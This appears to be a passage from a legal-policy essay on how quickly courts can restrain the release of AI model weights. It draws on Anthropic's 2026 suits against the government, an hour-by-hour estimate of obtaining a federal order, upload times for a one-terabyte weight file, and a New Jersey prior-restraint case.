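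Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 and asked for a TRO and a preliminary injunction, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recounts. Judge Rita Lin held a hearing on March 24 and granted the injunction on March 26. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper notice. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) set the company's bond at $100 and delayed the injunction for a week. The ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued and took effect after 24 days.

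Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic again on August 27. She noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. But Anthropic had to contest a second designation, under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, that court weighed the company's losses against national security and refused to suspend the designation, and on September 25 it upheld it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

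The Commerce Department took only about a day to prepare and send its letter on Fable 5 in June, and it lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the letter and the case had moved as fast as its suit against the Pentagon, an injunction would have taken effect about six days after the restrictions ended. An agency that can act by letter can delay a release before a court rules, while the company has to start the slower process of suing.

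### The release on a clock

Suppose the imaginary company makes its announcement at 9 a.m. on Monday, 75 hours before the release at noon on Thursday. The times below are estimates for a federal lawsuit. The fast estimates assume that officials have already tested the model, have settled on a legal basis for suing, and can find a judge at short notice. The slow estimates assume that officials are starting from a worrying announcement and that several agencies disagree.

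| Step | Fast estimate | Slow estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the plan and decide to sue | 3 hours (Monday noon) | 24 hours (Tuesday, 9 a.m.) |
| Prepare the complaint and sworn declarations | 9 hours (Monday, 9 p.m.) | 30 hours (Wednesday, 3 p.m.) |
| Clear classified evidence for the judge | 12 hours (Tuesday, 9 a.m.) | 24 hours (Thursday, 3 p.m.) |
| File and get a judge | 2 hours (Tuesday, 11 a.m.) | 3 hours (Thursday, 6 p.m.) |
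| Notify the company and hold a telephone hearing | 4 hours (Tuesday, 3 p.m.) | 18 hours (Friday noon) |
| Issue a written order | 2 hours (Tuesday, 5 p.m.) | 6 hours (Friday, 6 p.m.) |
| Get an emergency ruling on appeal | 18 hours (Wednesday, 11 a.m.) | 48 hours (Sunday, 6 p.m.) |

On the fast schedule, the judge rules 32 hours after the announcement and 43 hours before Thursday's release, which leaves time for an appeal. On the slow schedule, the government files six hours after the release and gets its order 30 hours after the release.

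The first three steps take 24 hours in the fast version and 78 in the slow one, so whether the government makes the deadline depends on them. The declarations are hard because an expert has to swear to what this model can do. Rule 65 requires specific facts, and a general fear about AI isn't enough. An expert who signs a declaration on Monday night about a model they first saw that morning will struggle under questioning.

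Classified evidence adds delays. Federal judges can see it without a security clearance, but their law clerks and the company's lawyers need one. The agency that owns the information has to approve its use, and somebody has to take it to the judge and store it securely. If none of the company's lawyers has a clearance, the judge may read evidence that the company can't answer, as happened to Bolton. That would undermine the two-sided hearing that *Carroll* requires. The officials could avoid much of this by relying on unclassified test results where they can.

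### Hours for an order, minutes for an upload

The release itself takes far less time. If the company stores each of the model's trillion weights in one byte, the file is about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Uploading it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second.

A judge may have even less time than that. The company could upload the file to a private page on Wednesday and make the page public at noon on Thursday by changing one setting. Somebody with a ten-gigabit connection could have a complete copy by about 12:13. An order at 12:05 might interrupt the first downloads if the company or its hosting service reacted immediately, but an order at 12:30 would probably come too late to keep the weights secret.

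If the company had posted the file without announcing it, even the fast schedule would have produced an order more than a day late. With 24 hours' warning, the order would still have been eight hours late. Officials who had prepared everything in advance could skip to the last steps and get an order about eight hours after filing began, but they would still need to know that a release was coming. No plausible improvement in court procedure would produce an order in time to stop an unexpected upload that takes 13 minutes.

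Advance warning made the same difference in the older cases. *The Progressive* showed officials its article before printing it, and they stopped publication in time. The *New York Times* gave no warning, and Cody Wilson posted his gun files earlier than he had announced, so both had already published when a judge acted.

This gives a developer that distrusts the government a reason not to announce a release beforehand. Without an announcement, outside researchers lose a chance to raise problems while the company can still fix them. The voluntary reviews in President Trump's June 2026 executive order could give officials up to 30 days' warning, but a developer might decline to take part if it expected a lawsuit at the end.

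Officials who do get early warning can sue before the company has decided to publish, but a judge may then say that no harm is imminent. If they wait for a firm date, they risk the criticism that xAI received. The sensible course is to finish testing and draft the declarations early, tell the company their concerns in writing, and file as soon as it commits to a date.

### Forty-one days in New Jersey

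A judge working this fast can easily get the law wrong, and a publisher normally has to obey the order anyway. This happened to *New Brunswick Today*, a local news outlet in New Jersey, in 2026. On May 28 it posted leaked security footage of guards at a high school finding an airsoft gun on a 16-year-old student. According to Reason, the footage contradicted the school board, which had assured parents that the lockdown that followed was "a routine security drill".

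The board sued the next day, a Friday. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order and Judgment Modifying Temporary Restraints* (2026) describes what followed. The case reached Judge Thomas McCloskey at about 2:45 p.m., and he scheduled a video hearing for 3:00. Lawyers for both sides took part, but the outlet had no time to file a written response. McCloskey relied heavily on a sworn statement from the school superintendent and watched the footage during the hearing, when someone sent him a link. That afternoon he ordered the outlet to take the video down, to stop writing about what it showed, and to post no other security footage from the district's schools. He later acknowledged doing this "without a First Amendment analysis".

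The outlet repeatedly asked higher courts for help. An appeals judge refused to suspend the order on June 1, and a state supreme court justice refused the next day. On June 9 the appeals court declined to hear the case, saying that the trial judge should consider the constitutional arguments first. When the outlet asked him to lift the order, he was on vacation, and his staff replied that he would hear the request on July 7. Further emergency requests failed on June 12 and 13. McCloskey had first offered June 29 for the hearing but moved it because the outlet's lawyer would be away, so the court did not cause all of the delay.

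On July 9, 41 days after the first order, the judge let the outlet describe the footage as long as it identified no students. It could repost the video only after it blurred the students' faces and the school board approved the edited version. He conceded that some of his original restraints "may have been overbroad", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *New Jersey newspaper ordered to unpublish video, put under gag order* (2026), but he also extended the new conditions to "the press" in general.

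No appeals court has ruled that either order was unlawful. Still, a ban on describing a newsworthy event is very hard to defend when the judge issued it without considering the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 1977, in a case about a neo-Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois, that a state imposing such a restraint must provide immediate appellate review or suspend the restraint. The New Jersey courts answered most of the emergency requests within a day or so, but their answers dealt with procedure and scheduling. For almost six weeks, no judge ruled on whether the Constitution allowed the ban.

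Rule 65 would not have applied in a state court. In federal court, the outlet could have argued after 14 days that the order had become a preliminary injunction and appealed it on that basis. If a federal judge restrained a developer on Wednesday, the developer could make the same argument two weeks later, but it would have missed its release date by then.

The New Jersey outlet appealed the revised order in late July. Sandefur (2026) announced on September 8, in *New Jersey Schools’ Egregious Violation of Free Speech Must Not Stand*, that the Goldwater Institute had just filed a brief supporting the outlet. This was more than three months after a hearing that the judge had arranged in fifteen minutes.
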